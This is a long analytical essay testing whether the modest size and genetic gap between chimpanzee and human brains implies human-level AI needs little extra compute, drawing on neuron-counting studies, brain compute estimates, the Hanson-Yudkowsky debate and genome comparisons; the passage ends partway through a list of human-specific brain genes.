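# Does the small difference between chimpanzee and human brains show that human-level intelligence needs little extra compute or genetic change?

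## The argument and what it claims

People who forecast the progress of artificial intelligence (AI) often compare humans with chimpanzees. A human brain is three to four times the size of a chimpanzee's, and the two species have similar numbers of genes. Yet humans have worked out physics and flown to the Moon, while chimpanzees have done nothing comparable. Some forecasters infer that going from a chimpanzee's intelligence to a human's takes little extra compute or genetic change, so engineers who built a machine as intelligent as a chimpanzee would soon have one as intelligent as a human.

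Humans and chimpanzees descend from a common ancestor that lived some six to seven million years ago, and both lines have been evolving since. The argument uses the chimpanzee as a stand-in for that ancestor, which works fairly well for brain size. Scientific American's *What Makes the Human Brain Special* puts the modern human brain at about three times the size of those of both the living great apes and the earliest hominins, the species on the human side of the split. Abilities leave far fewer traces than skulls do, so nobody can directly check how well chimpanzee behaviour reflects what the ancestor could learn or work out.

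### Sizes and costs

An order of magnitude is a factor of ten. A town of 5,000 people is one order of magnitude larger than a village of 500, and a city of 50,000 is two orders of magnitude larger than the village. A factor of three is about half an order of magnitude, and a factor of four is about 0.6 of one.

Forecasters use "compute" to mean calculation, and they measure it in two ways. Running compute is the number of calculations per second that a brain or a model performs while in use. Training compute is the total calculation used for learning over a model's training run or an animal's lifetime. For an animal, training compute is roughly running compute multiplied by the time spent learning. One rough figure for a human lifetime, from the online discussion of *Foom and doom 1: brain in a box in a basement*, is 3 × 10²³ calculations. Spread over thirty years, or about a billion seconds,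 that is about 3 × 10¹⁴ calculations per second.

Search effort is the work of finding a design, as distinct from the work of building or running it. A baker may spoil forty loaves before settling on a recipe that anyone can then follow. The search that produced the human brain took natural selection millions of years and a great many animals. Brain size is evidence about running compute and, through that, about training compute, but not about how hard the design was to find. A good deal of confusion in this debate comes from using the word "resources" for all of these.

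### The premises

Written out, the argument has five premises.

1. The human brain is only modestly larger than the chimpanzee brain.
2. The genetic difference between the two species is small.
3. The difference in ability between them is large.
4. The small physical difference caused the large difference in ability.
5. Artificial systems follow a similar relation between physical resources and ability.

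Therefore, human-level AI needs little more than chimpanzee-level AI.

Premises 1 and 2 are matters of measurement, but "modestly" and "small" have no meaning without a standard of comparison. A fourfold difference is small compared with a hundredfold one, but large compared with the differences among healthy adult humans.

Premise 3 is indisputable as a claim about species. But the chimpanzee-human gap can mean either the difference between what the two species have achieved, including the Moon landings, or the difference between what one chimpanzee and one human can do alone. No one reached the Moon through their own intelligence alone. Humans are far more numerous than chimpanzees and far better at passing on what they learn, so some of the gap between the species may owe little to the power of individual brains. The argument is valid only if premises 3 and 4 concern the same gap, so someone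 who uses the Moon landings to establish premise 3 cannot then read premise 4 as a claim about individual brains.

Premise 4, the causal step, is also ambiguous. "The small physical difference" might mean size alone, or size together with changes in how the brain grows and how its parts connect. Premise 2 here mainly supports the size-alone reading, since a small genetic difference seems to leave little room for redesign. How much room it leaves depends on what the differing genes do, which cannot be inferred from the percentage of shared DNA.

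Premise 5 links biology to engineering, so no fact about primates could establish it, and support has to come from the behaviour of artificial systems.

### Three conclusions

The word "little" in the argument's conclusion conceals at least three claims, which differ greatly in strength. Each needs a name:

- The bound: human intelligence did not require a brain a hundred times larger than a chimpanzee's.
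- The match: an AI at the chimpanzee's level would need only a few times more compute to reach the human level.
- The overshoot: the same increase again would carry the AI as far beyond humans as humans are beyond chimpanzees.

The bound follows almost entirely from premise 1. Humans have human intelligence with brains about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, so a hundredfold enlargement was not necessary. Premise 3 makes the bound interesting, because a limit on the brain size needed for a trivial gain would matter little. The bound would hold even if premises 2, 4 and 5 were all false. Even if better design produced nearly all of the gain, that design did not need a brain a hundred times larger.

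The match depends on premises 1, 3, 4 and 5 together, with premise 4 in its size-alone form. If the human brain is larger but also organised differently, and the organisation matters most, then an AI developer who only multiplied the compute of a chimpanzee-level system by four would have something like a chimpanzee with a much larger brain. The developer would still have to find the better organisation, and brain size doesn't show how much search that would take. The amount of brain tissue alone is clearly not enough in at least one respect, since four chimpanzees together have about as much brain as one human, yet, as Yudkowsky observed in *Hard Takeoff* (2008), nobody thinks of substituting four chimpanzees for one human.

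The claim that a system will overshoot human-level intelligence needs every premise that the claim of matching it needs, plus one that is not on the list, which is that the relation between compute and ability continues past the human point. It might not continue, because humans may owe much of their advantage to a change that brings a large gain only once, such as acquiring language. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, pointed out that a brain 25% larger than average cannot automatically yield superintelligence, because some humans already have brains that large.

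The related term "gentle scaling" refers to the claim that the resources needed rise slowly as intelligence rises. The name is confusing because "gentle" describes the growth in resources, while a graph of ability against compute would be steep, since a modest increase in compute produces a large gain in ability. Someone who believes in gentle scaling therefore has a reason to expect abrupt progress.

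The gain from extra compute depends heavily on the slope of capability against compute. Suppose the step from chimpanzee to human multiplies the compute required by a factor *r*, and every further step of the same size multiplies it by *r* again. A developer who increases compute tenfold then advances log 10 / log *r* steps, which is about 1.7 steps if *r* is 4 and half a step if *r* is 100.

But the comparison gives only one ratio, which fits many possible curves relating brain size to ability. If we set the chimpanzee brain at size 1 and the human brain at 4, we can call the gap in ability between them one unit. (This is a stipulation, because there is no agreed scale for measuring the two species.) If ability rises linearly with brain size, the next unit requires a brain of size 7, less than twice the human size. If each unit requires a brain four times as large, the next one requires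 size 16. If humans crossed a one-time threshold, another unit may not be possible at any size. All of these curves pass through the same two points, but the overshoot claim holds on only some of them.

### From the 2008 debate to the takeoff debate

An influential early version of the argument comes from late 2008, when the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated whether generally intelligent AIs could improve their own capabilities very quickly. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the blog posts; "foom" was their word for this rapid self-improvement. Much of the dispute was about whether one AI project could pull away from all its rivals. They later debated live, and Hanson wrote in *Debating Yudkowsky* (2011) that the question was whether the first movers in an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger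 fraction of their world than the pioneers of farming and industry had of theirs.

Yudkowsky's *Surprised by Brains* (2008) is a dialogue between a Believer and a Skeptic who have never seen intelligence at work and are arguing about what early humans might do with it. The Skeptic reasons that chimpanzees share 95% of their genome with hominids and so ought to be 95% as good at trading ideas. (How to count shared DNA is disputed.) The Believer replies that there might be "discontinuous returns on brain complexity" and, when the Skeptic asks why, offers several possible reasons without settling on one. Learning in childhood might compound, a slightly better capacity for abstraction might make the search for ideas much faster, or a brain might become powerful enough to control itself. The Believer adds a couple more possibilities and suggests that all of them may be true.

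So the comparison began as an argument about plausibility. Yudkowsky explained in the comments that it was mainly meant to counter absurdity bias, the habit of rejecting a prediction because it sounds strange. On the central point about rivalry, one commenter objected that useful genes hardly ever cross from one species to another, so chimpanzees could not copy whatever innovation gave early humans their lead, whereas human inventors lose part of their lead to imitators. Neither Yudkowsky nor the commenter was discussing how much compute intelligence requires.

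Yudkowsky made an argument about compute a week or so later, in *Hard Takeoff*. In the meantime, his *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (2008) had attributed the gap to a series of design improvements, each leading to the next. *Hard Takeoff* notes that humans have a brain three times as large as that of a standard primate of their body size, and a prefrontal cortex six times as large. Yudkowsky inferred that, given software improvements of the sort that natural selection made over the same period, linearly greater intelligence had not required exponentially greater computing power. He added that hominid brains grew fivefold in about five million years, while a successful AI might spread onto five thousand times as much hardware in five minutes.

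He hedged these claims heavily, and more so than many later users of the comparison. Although he is the writer people most readily associate with the overshoot, he raised a doubt about it. He wrote that a human might have not much more "cognitive horsepower" than a chimpanzee, with a few rearrangements that waste less of it. In that case, another sixfold increase would not take a human to the superhuman level. He also put little weight on shared DNA. He thought it only "lightly suggests" a critical threshold in general intelligence, because the time since the two lineages split was long enough for a good deal of complex adaptation.

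By 2013 Yudkowsky was explicit that the fourfold difference in brain size "tells us very little", because most of what separates humans from chimpanzees is almost certainly a matter of algorithms. He used the difference only as a bound, concluding that a hundredfold increase in hardware was not necessary, even after allowing for millions of years of improvement in the algorithms. He did not claim, in his treatment of brain size, that four times the compute would turn a chimpanzee-level AI into a human-level one. He still expected a fast intelligence explosion, but on other grounds, chiefly the returns on better cognitive design.

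He may have slightly overstated what the bound shows. He took it as evidence against models in which each linear gain in cognition requires exponentially more hardware. It does count against steep versions, such as a hundredfold increase for each step the size of the chimpanzee-human gap. But a hardware requirement that quadruples with each such step is also exponential, and it fits the fourfold difference exactly. Ten of those steps would require about a million times as much compute.

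Later writers separated arguments that the blog posts had combined. AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasting, describes two. *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (artificial general intelligence, roughly a machine with human breadth) presents one called "hominid variation", which starts from evolutionary time. Humans are vastly more successful in certain ways than other hominids, and only a short evolutionary distance separates them, which suggests a jump in the returns to intelligence "if not in intelligence" itself. Individual humans may have become much cleverer, or they may only have begun to benefit much more from being clever. The other argument, "brain scaling", concerns compute. AI Impacts says that if we speculate that brain size is the main relevant difference between humans and their hominid relatives, then more hardware should make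 AI systems disproportionately better. This speculation is the size-alone form of premise 4.

The comparison now comes up mostly in the debate over takeoff, the period in which AI goes from moderately useful to far more capable than humans. Forecasters dispute whether takeoff would last years or much less time, and whether it would break from earlier trends. These are separate questions, and *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* (2020) argued that Yudkowsky's 2008 arguments can also support a takeoff that is fast but continuous.

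Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who expects a more gradual takeoff, replied to the chimpanzee comparison in a 2018 essay. He argued that evolution was not optimising chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas AI developers will be optimising their systems for it. Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) resumed the disagreement in a written exchange. Yudkowsky argued there that chimpanzees have at least 95% of the human "brain tech" but less than 10% of the human impact on the environment, so a precursor can contain nearly all of a technology and achieve almost nothing with it. "Natural selection moves by adding genes, and not too many of them", he wrote, and from this he concluded that a small change to a chimpanzee-like design can open up a very wide range of new abilities. This argument depends on premise 2 and on premise 4 in its redesign form. It could succeed even if human and chimpanzee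 brains were the same size, and what matters most to it is how much search it takes to find the change.

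## How much larger the human brain is, in cells and in compute

The argument's first premise is that the human brain is only modestly larger than the chimpanzee brain. The ratio varies somewhat depending on whether the brains are compared by mass, number of neurons (nerve cells), number of synapses (the junctions where neurons signal to one another) or energy use. Researchers have weighed the brains of both species and counted some of the cells, but several of the chimpanzee figures are estimates.

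| Measure | Human | Chimpanzee | Ratio | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain mass | 1,500 g | 400 g | 3.8 | Both weighed |
| Neurons, whole brain | 86 billion | 28 billion | 3.1 | Human counted, chimpanzee predicted from brain size |
| Cortical neurons | 16 billion | 7.4 billion | 2.2 | Both counted, the chimpanzee figure from half of one brain |
| Synapses | 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ | No separate figure | 3 to 4 | Estimated |
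| Energy use per day | 516 kcal | 168 kcal | 3.1 | Both calculated from neuron numbers |

Suzana Herculano-Houzel, a neuroscientist whose laboratory produced many of these numbers, puts the human brain at 1,500 grams and the chimpanzee brain at 400 grams in her chapter of *In the Light of Evolution* (2013). The human brain is therefore 3.75 times as heavy, which some people round up to four.

"Three times" can mean several things. It is roughly the ratio of total neurons, and human brains are also about three times the size of gorilla and orangutan brains. Sometimes it means that the human brain is three times as large as expected for a primate with a human-sized body, the figure Yudkowsky used in *Hard Takeoff*. Herculano-Houzel and Kaas (2011), in *Gorilla and Orangutan Brains Conform to the Primate Cellular Scaling Rules*, questioned what this figure shows, because great apes may simply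 have unusually large bodies. The expected size depends on which species go into the calculation. *The Human Brain in Numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, 2009) reports that the human brain is within 10% of the size expected from a sample of other primates that excludes the great apes.

For an argument about compute, the brain's absolute size is more relevant than its size relative to the body, because the same brain in a smaller body would have no more computing power.

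### How researchers count neurons

For many years, the standard textbook figure for the human brain was 100 billion neurons. When Herculano-Houzel and a colleague asked senior neuroscientists about this figure in 2007, most believed somebody had established it, but none could name the original source.

The usual method for counting neurons, stereology, is to count the cells inside small sampling volumes in thin slices of tissue and then extrapolate to the whole. This works well when the tissue is fairly uniform, but extrapolating to a whole brain is much harder because the density of neurons varies widely, even within a single structure.

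Herculano-Houzel's group gets around the problem by dissolving the tissue. Their method, the isotropic fractionator, goes as follows:

1. Researchers divide a preserved brain into its main parts, such as the cerebral cortex (the outer layer) and the cerebellum (a dense structure at the back), and cut each part into pieces.
2. They grind the pieces in a detergent solution, which breaks the outer membranes of the cells but leaves the nuclei intact.
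3. They shake the liquid until the nuclei are evenly spread through a known volume.
4. They stain every nucleus with a blue dye, count the nuclei in small samples under a microscope and multiply up to the full volume.
5. They add a red label that attaches to NeuN, a protein found in the nuclei of neurons but not of other brain cells, and work out what fraction of the nuclei are red.

If the samples imply that one part of a brain contains 10 billion nuclei, and 40% of them turn red, that part has about 4 billion neurons. The unevenness of the original tissue no longer matters, because any drop of well-mixed liquid is much like any other.

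The red label misses a few kinds of neuron, but these neurons are too few to affect the totals, according to *Dogs Have the Most Neurons, Though Not the Largest Brain*, a study that used the method on carnivores. Miller, Balaram and colleagues (2014), in *Three counting methods agree on cell and neuron number*, tested the method on the primary visual cortex of one chimpanzee. They used two versions of the fractionator on the right half of the brain and stereology on the left, and all three gave similar totals of about a billion cells. The method destroys the tissue, so it can't show how the neurons were connected.

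A bigger weakness is the small number of brains counted. The figure of 86 billion neurons is the average for four men aged 50 to 71, whose counts ranged from 79 to 95 billion. In a later study, five women aged 71 to 84 without dementia averaged only 67 billion. The blog essay *86 Billion Neurons in the Human Brain Explain Our Human Nature* (2026) sets out these counts and suggests that wartime malnutrition or other differences in life history may explain some of the shortfall. The samples are too small, and their ages too different, to establish a difference between the sexes. *Eighty-six billion and counting* (Goriely, 2024) concludes that nobody can properly justify the 86 billion figure and that estimates range from 61 to 99 billion. Christopher von Bartheld, who has worked with Herculano-Houzel on the history of cell counting, replied that human brains naturally vary and that a rough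 average is still useful.

Goriely's criticism matters less for the chimpanzee comparison than it might seem. If we keep the chimpanzee at 28 billion neurons, his range gives human-to-chimpanzee ratios between 2.2 and 3.5, all far below ten.

Herculano-Houzel predicted the chimpanzee figure of 28 billion neurons from the general relation between brain size and neuron number in primates. Because that figure already depends on brain size, the ratio of 3.1 for total neurons gives little independent support to the ratio of 3.8 for mass.

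Cortical neurons have actually been counted in only one chimpanzee. Collins, Turner and colleagues (2016), in *Cortical cell and neuron density estimates in one chimpanzee hemisphere*, sampled 742 places across half of its neocortex, which makes up nearly all of the cortex. They estimated 3.7 billion neurons in that half, or 7.4 billion when doubled. This is close to the earlier estimate of 8 billion in *The elephant brain in numbers*.

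The figure of 16 billion neurons for the human cortex is uncertain. *The uniqueness of the human brain*, a review, lists three studies with averages of 10.2, 16.5 and 21 billion, and within each study the largest individual count was at least about twice the smallest. Compared with the chimpanzee's 7.4 billion, those averages give ratios of 1.4, 2.2 and 2.8. The cortex is the part of the brain most associated with reasoning and language, and by this measure the human advantage is smaller than the threefold or fourfold figure used in most versions of the argument.

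The energy figures add almost no information beyond the neuron counts. Herculano-Houzel found that brains use about 6 kcal a day per billion neurons, which comes to 516 kcal for a human. The same rate gives 168 kcal for the predicted 28 billion neurons of a chimpanzee. The human figure is 3.1 times the chimpanzee figure because both are neuron counts multiplied by six.

### Why a primate brain gains neurons cheaply

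The prediction for chimpanzees relies on a pattern among primates, in which larger brains have more neurons, almost in proportion to their size. *Cellular scaling rules for primate brains* (Herculano-Houzel, Collins and colleagues, 2007) found this pattern in six species, and *Scaling Rules for the Brains of an Extended Number of Primate Species* (Gabi, Collins and colleagues, 2010) found that it also held for five more and for humans.

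Rodents follow a different pattern. If *M* is the mass of a brain and *N* is the number of neurons in it, the fitted rules are:

- For rodents, *M* is proportional to *N* raised to the power 1.55.
- For primates, *M* is proportional to *N* raised to the power 1.056.

As rodent brains gain neurons, the average neuron, including its branches and connections, gets larger, while in primates it stays about the same size. A rodent lineage that evolves ten times as many neurons therefore ends up with a brain about 35 times as heavy, compared with about 11 times for a primate lineage.

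The capybara, a giant rodent, has a 75 g brain with 1.6 billion neurons. The capuchin monkey's brain is smaller, at 52 g, but has 3.7 billion neurons.

How heavy would a rodent's brain have to be to hold as many neurons as a human's? According to the rodent rule, a brain weighing 1.5 kg would have about 12 billion neurons. A human has 86 billion, which is about 7.2 times as many. Raising 7.2 to the power 1.55 gives roughly 21, so the brain would have to weigh about 21 times 1.5 kg, or 32 kg. Herculano-Houzel's own figure is 35 kg, and most of the difference comes from rounding the 12 billion. Either figure is several times the 9 kg that she gives for the blue whale, the heaviest brain known. (Neuron numbers also matter when comparing humans with elephants, whales and birds, whose brains follow rules of their own.)

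The rules also explain why the human-chimpanzee ratio is a little smaller for neurons than for mass. Under the primate rule, a brain 3.75 times as heavy has about 3.5 times as many neurons. Humans also have slightly fewer neurons than the rule predicts for a 1.5 kg brain (86 billion instead of 93 billion), which lowers the ratio to about 3.2. Under the rodent rule, the same increase in mass would give only about 2.3 times as many neurons.

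### What "a scaled-up primate brain" means

Herculano-Houzel describes the human brain as a linearly scaled-up primate brain, meaning it has about as many neurons as one would expect in a primate brain of its size. "Linearly" refers to the relation between neurons and mass, not between neurons and intelligence.

The human brain fits the primate pattern better as a whole than in its parts. For a primate brain of 1.5 kg, the 2009 calculations predict 25 billion neurons in the cortex and 61 billion in the cerebellum. The human figures are 16 billion and 69 billion. Herculano-Houzel calls the cortex "slightly below expectations", but it has about a third fewer neurons than predicted. The total is still close to the prediction because four-fifths of human neurons are in the cerebellum. By 2013, with more species in the comparison, she reported that the human cortex and cerebellum each fitted the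 primate pattern.

Even if two brains have exactly the number of neurons that the rule predicts, they can still differ in their wiring, their cell types or how much of the cortex serves each function. Herculano-Houzel accepts that such differences may contribute to human cognition, and her early counts covered only large divisions of the brain, not the separate areas within the cortex. Her results support premise 1 and make the size-alone form of premise 4 more plausible than it would be if the human brain broke the primate pattern, but they can't show that size alone caused the difference in ability.

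Neuron counts also don't show how much ability an extra neuron adds. Herculano-Houzel notes that humans have roughly three times as many neurons as gorillas, and that gorillas, if they follow the primate rule, have roughly three times as many as baboons. Anyone who thinks that a threefold increase produced human intelligence has to explain why the threefold increase from baboons to gorillas didn't have a similar effect. She suggests that ability might rise exponentially with the number of neurons, or that brains might pass a threshold, so that the same ratio matters more in brains that are already large. Either possibility would explain the difference, but neuron counts alone can't show whether either is true.

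The rules describe species averages and may not hold among individuals. In preliminary data on rats of the same age, Herculano-Houzel found no correlation between brain size and number of neurons. Yudkowsky observes that some humans have brains 25% larger than average without being superintelligent. Those people may not have 25% more neurons, so they are weaker evidence about what additional neurons would do.

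### From size to running compute

Forecasters usually compare a brain with a computer by estimating how many floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s) would be enough to do what the brain does. A floating-point operation is a single arithmetic step, such as an addition or a multiplication. Open Philanthropy's *How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain* summarizes a detailed report on this question, whose author consulted more than thirty experts.

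That report relies most on a method that counts the signals passing between neurons. The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, and an average neuron fires between once every ten seconds and once a second, so between 10¹³ and 10¹⁵ signals cross synapses every second. If reproducing the effect of one signal takes 1 to 100 operations, matching the brain takes between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. The estimate assumes that this range also covers learning and that other kinds of signalling add comparatively little.

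The top of that range is ten thousand times the bottom, and other methods widen it further. Computers can partly do the job of the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, so one method estimates the compute that job takes and scales it up to the whole brain. The roboticist Hans Moravec's retina estimate implies 10¹² to 10¹⁵ calculations per second for the brain, while estimates from more recent artificial neural networks imply 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰.

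The report concludes that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough, given the right software, and that there is less than a 10% chance that the task needs more than 10²¹ FLOP/s. These are estimates of what would be enough, and the minimum might be much lower, just as a better engineer might have built a 100,000-brick bridge with half as many bricks.

The ratio between two brains is much steadier than either absolute figure. We can write a brain's running compute as

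*C* = *S* × *f* × *k*

where *S* is the number of synapses, *f* is how often a signal crosses an average synapse each second, and *k* is the number of operations needed to reproduce the effect of one signal. Most of the uncertainty is in *f* and *k*. But if chimpanzees and humans have the same *f* and the same *k*, both cancel when we divide one brain's compute by the other's, and only the ratio of synapses remains. Similarly, if one jar holds three times as many coins as another and all the coins are of the same kind, it holds three times as much money, whatever a coin is worth.

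Suppose the human brain has three times as many synapses as the chimpanzee brain. If the human brain runs at 10¹³ FLOP/s, the chimpanzee brain runs at about 3 × 10¹². Raising the human estimate to 10¹⁷ raises the chimpanzee estimate to about 3 × 10¹⁶, and the ratio is still three.

This comparison assumes that the two brains compute alike per synapse, but even the number of synapses is uncertain. In her 2013 chapter, Herculano-Houzel writes that synapses seem to be about equally dense across species, but that the evidence is sparse. If that is right, the number of synapses follows brain volume, and the human-to-chimpanzee ratio is close to 3.8. Davidson (2023), in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, uses a ratio of about three.

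Energy use provides some indirect evidence of how active synapses are. Glucose use per neuron is about the same in mice, rats, squirrels, monkeys, baboons and humans. Signalling uses energy, so if human neurons signalled ten times as intensively as those of other primates, they should use more glucose. However, the comparison did not include chimpanzees, and energy use doesn't measure how much useful work a brain does with each signal. It therefore seems reasonable to estimate that running a human brain takes three to four times as much compute as running a chimpanzee brain, or about twice as much if only cortical neurons matter.

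### Lifetime training compute

Training compute also depends on how long each species learns. Davidson observes that chimpanzees reach sexual maturity at around seven and can live to sixty, and infers that humans have one to two times as long to learn. The ratio is closer to two if we measure learning time by the length of childhood, and closer to one if we use maximum lifespan.

If the human brain is three times as large as the chimpanzee's, then a human's lifetime training compute is three to six times a chimpanzee's. Using the mass ratio of 3.75 would raise the upper end to 7.5. Both estimates count every second of the learning period as equally useful for learning, which is certainly a simplification.

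The absolute figures are again far less certain. A brain running at 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s would perform 10²² to 10²⁶ operations over thirty years, a range that includes the earlier figure of 3 × 10²³.

One participant in the online debate about takeoff puts the ratio at about ten. This estimate multiplies three for brain size by two for a longer childhood, then increases the result to account for changes in the brain's architecture. Size and childhood give a factor of six, so architecture has to supply a further factor of about 1.7, which the participant did not derive. Better architecture improves how well the brain uses its computation, so it belongs under effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. The estimate of ten is therefore best read as three to six times the compute, with a guess added for architecture.

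Davidson reaches a similar number in a different way, by estimating how much more compute it would take to train an AI model three times as large. He treats a model's parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, as the counterpart of synapses. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the amount of data. Under Chinchilla scaling, a rule for training language models, developers increase both in the same proportion. Tripling both requires nine times the compute, which Davidson rounds to ten.

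The figures of three to six times the compute and nine times the compute both start from a threefold difference in size, but they are based on different increases in data. Humans had at most about twice as long to learn as chimpanzees, whereas the enlarged model gets three times as much data. Davidson takes this as a reason to think that the model might gain more from a threefold enlargement than our ancestors did, in which case developers could match the human step with a smaller enlargement. If they used only three to six times the compute and still increased data in proportion to size, the model would be between 1.7 and 2.4 times as large. Scaling laws, the fitted formulas that relate a model's prediction error to its size, data and compute, estimate how much the error falls with each increase.

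### How long developers would take to add that much compute

If available training compute grows by a factor of *g* each year, it takes log *k* / log *g* years to grow by a factor of *k*. At fivefold annual growth, a threefold increase takes log 3 / log 5 ≈ 0.68 years, or about eight months.

| Increase in training compute | Fixed budget, cheaper computing only | Growth of 5 times a year | Growth of 100 times a year |
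|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 4 years | 8 months | 3 months |
| 6 times | 6.5 years | 13 months | 5 months |
| 9 times | 8 years | 16 months | 6 months |
| 10 times | 8.3 years | 17 months | 6 months |

The fixed-budget column assumes that the computation a dollar buys doubles every two and a half years, an estimate Davidson takes from the research group Epoch. Better algorithms would shorten these times. Davidson cites estimates that the compute needed for a standard image-recognition task was halving every 10 to 16 months. If that pace held more generally, a tenfold increase in effective compute on a fixed budget would take two to three years.

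Fivefold annual growth is a working assumption here, not a measurement of the current growth in training compute. Davidson forecast that effective compute would probably grow more than fivefold a year from when AI could readily do a fifth of the world's cognitive work until it could do all of it. He thought growth might reach a hundredfold a year. His forecast includes better algorithms, so raw compute would grow more slowly.

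Reading any of these times as the time from chimpanzee-level to human-level AI requires several assumptions:

- The two species' brains compute alike per synapse.
- The ratio of lifetime learning is a good guide to the ratio of training compute that an AI needs.
- Somebody has already built an AI at the chimpanzee's level, and there is a clear sense in which it is at that level.
- The AI's ability rises with compute as primate ability did, without any new design that developers would first have to find.
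- Developers can obtain enough suitable training data.
- The growth rate stays constant, and developers put the whole increase into a single training run.

The fourth assumption carries the most weight, because the table leaves out search effort altogether.

If all six hold, the growth rate matters more than the exact ratio between the brains. The time depends on the logarithm of the ratio, so raising the ratio from three to ten only about doubles the time. If the budget were fixed and compute grew only because computing got cheaper, instead of growing fivefold, the time would be nearly six times as long.

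## How small the genetic difference is, and what that shows

The argument's second premise is that humans and chimpanzees differ little genetically. People usually support it by saying that the two species have similar numbers of genes and that their DNA is about 99% identical. Both claims are roughly true, but neither shows how much the design of the brain changed.

DNA is a long chain of four kinds of chemical unit, which geneticists write as the letters A, C, G and T. One copy of the human genome, the complete set of human DNA, has about 3.1 billion letters. A gene is a stretch of DNA that cells copy into RNA, a related molecule. In a protein-coding gene, the RNA carries instructions for building a protein. Only one or two per cent of the genome codes for proteins. Regulatory DNA does not code for proteins but controls when, where and how strongly genes act.

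### Gene counts

Yoo, Rhie and colleagues (2025), in *Complete sequencing of ape genomes*, sequenced the genomes of six ape species almost from end to end: the chimpanzee, the bonobo, the gorilla, two orangutans and the siamang. They counted 22,114 to 23,735 protein-coding genes in each species. Slightly more than 1,000 genes appeared to have been gained, duplicated or lost compared with humans.

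Lists of human protein-coding genes usually contain about 20,000. The total depends on the rules for what counts as a gene, so these figures don't show that chimpanzees have more genes than people. Yoo and colleagues checked 19,244 primate genes for ones largely restricted to humans and found only six candidates. That is compatible with a thousand gene gains and losses, because an extra copy of an old gene raises the count but isn't a gene that other apes lack altogether.

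Similar gene counts are weak evidence of similar brains. The roundworm *C. elegans* is a millimetre long and has 302 neurons, but it has about 20,000 protein-coding genes, roughly as many as a human. Very different animals also share many genes. *Zebrafish as an Integrative Model for Central Nervous System Research* reports that about 70% of human genes have at least one zebrafish counterpart. Some have two, because an ancestor of the zebrafish duplicated its entire genome, but the extra copies are not evidence that zebrafish are more complex than humans.

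Gene number is a poor measure of complexity because cells use the same genes in different combinations. If the character of a cell depended on just 100 genes, each either on or off, there would be 2¹⁰⁰ possible combinations, or about 10³⁰. Cells can also cut and join the RNA from one gene in several ways to make different proteins. A species can therefore change a great deal while keeping almost the same list of genes.

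### The 99% figure

The similarity figure predates genome sequencing. King and Wilson (1975), in *Evolution at two levels in humans and chimpanzees*, found that the two species' large molecules were very similar, although their anatomy and ways of life were not. They proposed that mutations affecting gene control explain the major biological differences more than changes in proteins do. According to a Macmillan textbook, the reasoning is that a small change in a control region that switches a gene on and off could have major consequences for the whole organism.

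According to *Differences between human and chimpanzee genomes and their implications in gene expression*, the early estimate of a 1% difference came from comparing protein-coding sequences, which left out most of the genome. The first draft of the chimpanzee genome, published in 2005, allowed a much broader comparison. Where researchers could line up the two species' DNA, they found about 35 million single-letter differences, or 1.23%.

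Some of those differences are only variations within one species. *The Jewels of Our Genome* explains that removing them leaves about 1.06%, or roughly one difference per 100 letters. Two humans differ at about one letter in 1,000.

Besides changing single letters, genomes gain and lose stretches of DNA. This is like adding a word to "the cat sat" to get "the big cat sat", after which the letters no longer line up and comparing them one by one from the start is useless. *What makes us human* reports that these gains and losses came to roughly 90 million letters in the 2005 comparison, so they affected more DNA than the single-letter changes did. *Discovery of Human Inversion Polymorphisms by Comparative Analysis* cites an estimate that the human and chimpanzee genomes are about 95% identical when insertions and deletions are included.

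Even the letter-by-letter figure depends on how much of the genome researchers can line up. *MUMmer4*, a paper on a genome-alignment program, reports 98.07% identity across 2.78 billion letters. The 2005 comparison covered 2.4 billion letters, used less complete versions of both genomes, and may have counted fewer of the small insertions and deletions.

The complete ape genomes published in 2025 made the difference look larger again, because they included repetitive and duplicated regions that earlier work had mostly left out. Yoo and colleagues found that 12.5% to 27.3% of an ape genome either failed to align with another species' genome or didn't match it one to one. This range covers comparisons across the apes, not just between humans and chimpanzees.

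The 73 to 87% match between the chimpanzee and human genomes understates how alike their genes are. Part of the unmatched share reflects the difficulty of aligning repeats, and much of the unmatched DNA has no known bearing on the brain. For example, blocks of repeats near the ends of chromosomes make up about 4% of the chimpanzee genome, and their function is unknown. But some unmatched regions are rich in genes, and the 99% figure excludes them.

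The choice of unit can also make the species look very different. *Eighty percent of proteins are different between humans and chimpanzees* counts a protein as different if its sequence differs at all. Proteins are chains of amino acids, and a protein with 400 of them that differs in two is still 99.5% identical. Most proteins can therefore differ between the species even if nearly all their amino acids are the same.

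None of these percentages measures how much two species differ in ability. *Contrasting patterns of Organismal versus Molecular Evolution* (Carr, 2010) describes two comparisons from King and Wilson's work that show this. Some fruit fly species look identical but differ more genetically than humans and chimpanzees do. Chimpanzee genes have also changed about as much as human genes since the two lineages split. If the number of changed DNA letters determined the gain in ability, the chimpanzee line should have gained about as much as ours.

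### Changes that affect the developing brain

The function of the differing DNA is more informative than its amount. *Keeping the balance*, a review of brain evolution, cites an estimate of 856 genes with changes specific to the human line, 71 of them related to the development or function of the nervous system. It adds that the protein-coding parts of brain genes are generally well conserved between humans and other primates, which fits King and Wilson's proposal that changes in gene regulation matter more than changes in proteins.

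But some of the best-studied changes are new genes that arose by duplication. When a stretch of DNA is copied, the original gene can keep doing its old job while the copy changes. Three examples come up repeatedly:

- *ARHGAP11B* arose about five million years ago through a partial duplication, according to *Origin and Evolution of Genes in Eukaryotes*. In the mouse cortex, it makes basal progenitors, a type of cell that divides to produce neurons, multiply and renew themselves.
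- *NOTCH2NL* also promotes the multiplication of these progenitors and the production of cortical neurons.
- *SRGAP2C* arose about 2.4 million years ago. It increases the density of spines, the tiny projections on neurons where many synapses form, and slows the maturation of the cortex, as *Possible roles of deep cortical neurons and oligodendrocytes in the neural basis of human sociality* describes.

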